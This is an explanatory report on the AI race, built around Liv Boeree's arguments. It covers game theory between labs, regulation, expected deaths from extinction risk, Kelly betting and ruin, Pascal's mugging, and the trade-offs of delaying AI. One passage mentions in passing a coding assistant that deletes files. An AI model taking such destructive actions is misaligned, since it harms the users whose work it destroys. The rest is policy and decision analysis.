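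In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), the guest objects that "if I don't, they will" is a learned way of thinking that people can unlearn. The episode's description goes too far in claiming that game theory treats cooperation as irrational, since cooperation is an equilibrium in the second version of the game. Unlearning mistrust could be enough in that version, but it would not help in the first, where a lab gains by rushing even when it is certain that the other will be careful.

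The people who run the labs also have their own payoffs. In the TED talk, Boeree called for leaders willing to sacrifice their own success for the greater good. A commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory replied to Boeree's forum post *TED talk on Moloch and AI* that such leaders might be fired. The commenter thought it more important to reduce the disadvantage of refusing to race. This is a good correction, and it fits Boeree's own slogan, "Don't hate the players, change the game".

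One way to lower that cost is to reward safety. Boeree pointed out in the talk that car companies compete to make safer cars, and she suggested that AI labs compete on security and alignment research. Competition pushes labs to fix faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant that deletes files, but it does much less to prevent rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. Car buyers pay for airbags, which protect them, but regulators had to require cleaner exhaust because it mostly protects strangers.

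Repeated dealings can help too. Suppose the labs play the original game again and again, and each is careful until the other rushes, then rushes for ever. Rushing first gains a lab 1 point now (4 instead of 3) but costs it 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round has a chance d of being followed by another, being careful pays when

3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d / (1 − d), which means d ≥ 1/3.

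Labs seem to meet this condition easily, since they release new models every few months. But each lab also has to be able to see whether the other is cutting corners, and much of that happens in private. The threat also fails if a lab believes the next system will give it a permanent lead, because it then expects that later rounds won't matter.

Regulation changes the payoffs directly. In the original table, a guaranteed fine of more than 1 point for rushing would make being careful the better choice whatever the other lab did. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 2 points. Boeree told Hear This Idea that regulation of businesses such as casinos and polluters has worked imperfectly but is the best tool so far for limiting harm to outsiders.

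She also cites three international successes. The Montreal Protocol banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 60,000 weapons to about 12,000, and twelve countries signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty to reserve the continent for peaceful purposes. These cases show that rivals can cooperate, but each required a smaller sacrifice than slowing down AI would. Industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals, the nuclear powers kept more than enough weapons to deter one another, and Antarctica offered little immediate profit. AI labs would have to give up speed in a very valuable market.

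IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed a slowdown in September 2026, while Senator Murphy called for binding rules. The investor Michael Burry was suspicious of the motives behind industry warnings about AI, arguing that they could also serve the companies' competitive interests and their plans to go public, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026).

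Bayes' theorem suggests giving these statements little weight as evidence for or against a leader's sincerity. A leader who sincerely wants to slow down would endorse a slowdown, but so would one who only wants rivals to slow down. A step that risks a competitive disadvantage, such as letting outside inspectors in before competitors do, would be much better evidence.

An agreed limit on AI capabilities would constrain the labs more, provided they could check one another's compliance. Suppose they all promised to stop at a certain score on some test until they had shown adequate safeguards. If the test were easy to game, a lab could keep its score under the limit while continuing to race, and its rivals would have little reason to hold back.

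A deal among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Kokotajlo has proposed a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together, which he discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In April 2026, Boeree hosted Kokotajlo and the former Trump adviser Dean Ball on *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* for an "anti-debate" on whether governments or markets should control AI. Each had to make the best case for the other's position before they looked for common ground.

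## Small chances of catastrophe: expected value when there is no second hand

Whether to slow AI down depends on how much is at stake, and Boeree thinks people are bad at judging large stakes. She told Carroll that people cope well with everyday numbers because they evolved in groups of about 150 and rarely had to count much higher. They can tell a 30% chance from a 70% one, but they treat 10% as "a never" and 85% as nearly certain.

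People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, which is known as scope insensitivity. In Boeree's example of an oil spill, someone who hears that a million birds are dying may feel a little sadder than if it were a thousand, but not a thousand times sadder. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics pointed out that the survey described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so some people may reasonably have thought that all three losses were small.

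No one could feel a thousand times sadder about a disaster a thousand times worse. There is nothing wrong with that, but people make a mistake when they let the feeling decide how much to spend. Poker only partly corrects this mistake. Boeree can reasonably stay calm about a 12% chance of winning a pot when there is another hand to come, but anyone that calm about a 12% chance of disaster would ignore it.

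A column in The Irish Times, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), says that humans then have an almost 90% chance of still existing, and advises readers to make the most of it. This is good reasoning for the headline's question of whether to invest in a pension, because one person's savings don't change the risk and are useful only if people survive. A government choosing safety rules may be able to change the risk, so it has to consider the 10%.

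### Ten per cent of everyone

Boeree explained to Topol how effective altruists decide which problems to tackle first. Some problems have a known toll, such as a tropical disease that kills a certain number of people every day. Others are dangers that civilization may face over the next thirty years. If such a danger has a 10% probability, effective altruists count 10% of the deaths it would cause, and that may make it the biggest problem of all.

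This is expected value with lives in place of dollars. For a world of 8 billion people, it gives:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 |

Even at 0.1%, the expected deaths are more than ten times the number of people malaria kills in a year.

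The table counts only people alive now. When Boeree discussed a 0.1% risk with Carroll, she multiplied it by the "100 billion or so lives" she expected over the next century, which gives 100 million expected deaths. Her figure is about five times too high. Adding roughly 12 billion births to the people alive now gives 20 billion lives and 20 million expected deaths. The ranking also depends on whose lives count. Boeree told Topol that people who give weight to animals may conclude that factory farming is the biggest problem.

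### How much the effort helps

Expected deaths measure the size of a problem. To decide whether to work on it, a donor or researcher also needs to know how much the work would lower the risk:

expected lives saved = reduction in the chance of extinction × 8 billion.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives the example of his colleague Jacob Tsimerman in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and set up an institute for mathematicians who want to help. Gowers writes that if they could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is right if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If it falls by 0.1% of its current level, from 10% to 9.99%, the figure is about 800,000. The reduction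 is an assumption in both cases, and Tsimerman expects that a treaty to slow AI development would do far more, at least in the short term.

Boeree told Topol that bed nets save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion would save 200,000 people from malaria. A $1 billion AI safety programme would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 40,000, or 0.0025 percentage points. The required reduction seems small, which helps explain why the argument persuades some donors. But researchers can test bed nets by comparing villages with and without them, while no one can observe such a small change in the chance of extinction.

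The programme might increase the risk. The founders of OpenAI started the lab in 2015 partly out of concern for safety, yet Boeree told Fridman in 2022 that the arrival of rivals to DeepMind had created the race. If a programme has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average reduction is only 0.01 points, and the expected saving falls from 8 million lives to 800,000.

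### Staking the whole bankroll

A poker player who loses the $50 call can play the next hand. Boeree told Carroll that players get used to bad luck because they may play 10,000 hands in a week and will lose several of them despite having a 99% chance of winning. They survive by staking only a small share of their bankroll, the money they have set aside for poker. Boeree likewise risked only the price of the qualifying tournament on the way to her win at Sanremo.

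Small stakes protect players from ruin, a loss that ends play, so that later good odds cannot make up for it. Suppose a player with $1,000 can repeatedly take a bet that doubles the stake with 60% probability and otherwise loses it. Staking everything has a positive expected value, because 0.6 × $2,000 is $1,200, a gain of $200. But the chance of surviving ten rounds is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The average result after ten rounds is still $6,192, because the rare survivor has $1,024,000.

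The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, finds the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. Since each win or loss multiplies the bankroll, the rule maximizes the average of its logarithm. If the player stakes a share f each time, that average grows per round by

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, or 20% of the bankroll. For any bet that pays even money, the Kelly share is twice the chance of winning, minus one. At a 51% chance it is only 2%. Ten rounds of the 60% bet, starting with $1,000, compare as follows:

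| | Staking everything | Staking 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $6,192 | $1,480 |
| Result after six wins and four losses | $0 | $1,223 |
| Chance of finishing ahead | 0.6% | 63% |
| Result after ten losses | $0 | $107 |

The Kelly player gives up most of the average gain to stay in the game. The poker player Chris Sparks, in *Optimizing Investment Sizing with the Kelly Criterion*, teaches the same rule to investors. Many people stake even less, and *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this lowers growth slightly but makes ruin much less likely. Staking less also protects players who overestimate their chances. A player who stakes 20% on an estimated 60% chance of winning, when the true chance is 52%, will typically lose about 1.2% of the bankroll a round, even though every bet has a positive expected value.

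The post adds that the Kelly rule assumes people want the fastest long-run growth, which isn't always true. Boeree's advice that small donors should ignore risk is one exception, because other donors carry on if one gift fails. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no one to carry on.

Humanity also can't stake only 20% of its existence. It can reduce the chance of losing, for example by testing AI systems more carefully, but everyone is exposed to whatever risk remains. Small risks build up when repeated. If every new generation of AI carried an independent 1% chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and a 50% chance of surviving 69. The danger would build up more slowly if the risks had a common cause, because each safe generation would then be evidence that the next was safer.

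Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors. In March 2022, Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. He said he would, treating it as a pure hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nothing, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to something enormously valuable. The chance of surviving ten rounds is about 0.12%. Expected value alone can't show he was wrong, because the average number of Earths rises every round. People who refuse the game have to argue either that a second Earth is worth less than the first, or that an average is a poor guide when a loss is final.

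FTX collapsed that November. A commentary in Fortune (2022) blamed Bankman-Fried's philosophy of "high-risk, high-reward bets", but also described poor oversight and mishandled client money. A jury later convicted him of fraud, so the collapse is weak evidence that his bets were too big. According to the blog post *SBF's Stupid Bet*, he thought of the world as a game and missed that someone who loses a game can shuffle and play again, while gambling on the fate of humanity is "far different".

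### The bets Boeree objects to

Boeree has made part of the ruin argument. She told Carroll that extinction would reduce humanity's options to zero. On Hear This Idea she said that a misaligned AI could "permanently curtail" the growth of complexity, and that Win-Win, her imagined opposite of Moloch, wants to keep the game going. She clearly thinks extinction is especially bad because it is permanent. But she did not compare this to bankroll management in either interview, or when she discussed existential risk with Fridman. That comparison is this report's own illustration.

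When asked on Hear This Idea which bets are unwise, Boeree objected to exploitation, such as paying homeless people to fight each other, and didn't mention ruin. She wasn't much troubled by a man who bet that he could live in a hotel bathroom for a month, because the bet was his own idea.

Her answer fits her case for precaution with AI. She told Topol that the case holds even if the chance of disaster is very small, because developers are gambling with the lives of people who aren't part of the game. This argument is about consent, and it can lead to different conclusions from the argument about ruin. An experiment that might kill a thousand bystanders would not threaten humanity's survival, but the bystanders could still object that no one had asked them. A public vote to accept a 5% chance of extinction would weaken the objection about consent without reducing the danger of ruin.

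Applied strictly, the consent argument would forbid too much, including flying airliners over people who never agreed to the risk of a crash. The argument needs a threshold below which a risk is acceptable, and Boeree didn't give Topol one.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster justifies action however unlikely it is, anyone can justify any demand by describing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest. A promise of more than $100 trillion then gives handing over the wallet a positive expected value. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can promise more.

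One of Boeree's remarks to Carroll is open to this objection. She said that even a 0.01% chance of extinction would matter because of all the people who might live in the future, and she couldn't say how many there would be. With no limit on that number, the same reasoning would apply to a chance of one in a trillion.

The 10% she used with Topol is different because it is large enough to matter even if we count only people alive today. Estimates for AI are often whole percentages, such as the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers, and even the low ones are far above one in a trillion. The economist Noah Smith once put extinction at 0.1% and the collapse of civilization at perhaps 1%, but later told Liron Shapira in an interview that his estimate had risen. Governments already act on chances of this size. In February 2025, astronomers briefly gave an asteroid big enough to destroy a city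 about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They observed it with large telescopes and within about a week had almost ruled out an impact.

The objection can also be made about individual work, because one person's chance of preventing the disaster is much smaller than the chance of the disaster. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, but people usually judge voting by what voters can achieve together. If 10,000 researchers jointly lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would account on average for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, or 8,000 expected lives. This assumes the group can achieve such a reduction, which is uncertain but not absurd. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an unlimited number of future people would still be a Pascal's mugging.

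### What caution costs

Delaying AI also delays its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 6 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by

6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

If AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Whether it would do so depends mostly on what safety researchers did with the time. The threshold also depends on what one counts. If AI could extend lives by centuries, counting years of life would raise the threshold, because people alive today would gain much more from getting AI sooner. Counting future generations would lower it, because they would lose little from a delay and everything from extinction.

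A delay would also expose humanity for longer to other dangers that AI might help to remove. Boeree told Fridman that the strongest argument for racing to build AI as capable as people was that humanity might need something very wise to help it coordinate, and might not survive without it. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI would end them, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay would have to lower the risk from AI by more than that to reduce the overall risk of extinction. Boeree still told Fridman that gaining time would be good.

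Boeree is willing to weigh benefits against risks. Another example she gave Fridman was DEEP VZN, an American programme to collect unknown viruses from the wild. She feared it would publish their genomes. She thought the programme might speed up vaccine development by a couple of days, with an expected death toll of anywhere from tens of millions to billions. Her numbers were off the cuff, and the programme's supporters hoped for larger benefits. But she said she would support dangerous research if its benefits clearly outweighed its risks, after allowing for unknown ones. That standard is more permissive than the near-certain proof she asked for when she spoke to Topol about AI.

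Safety measures can also threaten freedom. Boeree told Topol that she didn't want AI to teach terrorists how to build a pathogen far worse than COVID, but that central control over what people may read would be awful too. She said people must avoid either "tyranny or self-terminating chaos", but admitted she didn't know how.

The ruin argument also applies to tyranny. A government that used AI to watch everyone might be impossible to remove, so the loss of freedom could be permanent. Some precautions carry little risk of tyranny. Boeree pointed out that some companies that make DNA to order do very little checking. Stricter screening of their orders would make pathogens harder to build, and it wouldn't limit what anyone can read. Monitoring every powerful computer might prevent more disasters, but it would require an authority that people could still remove if it abused its power.
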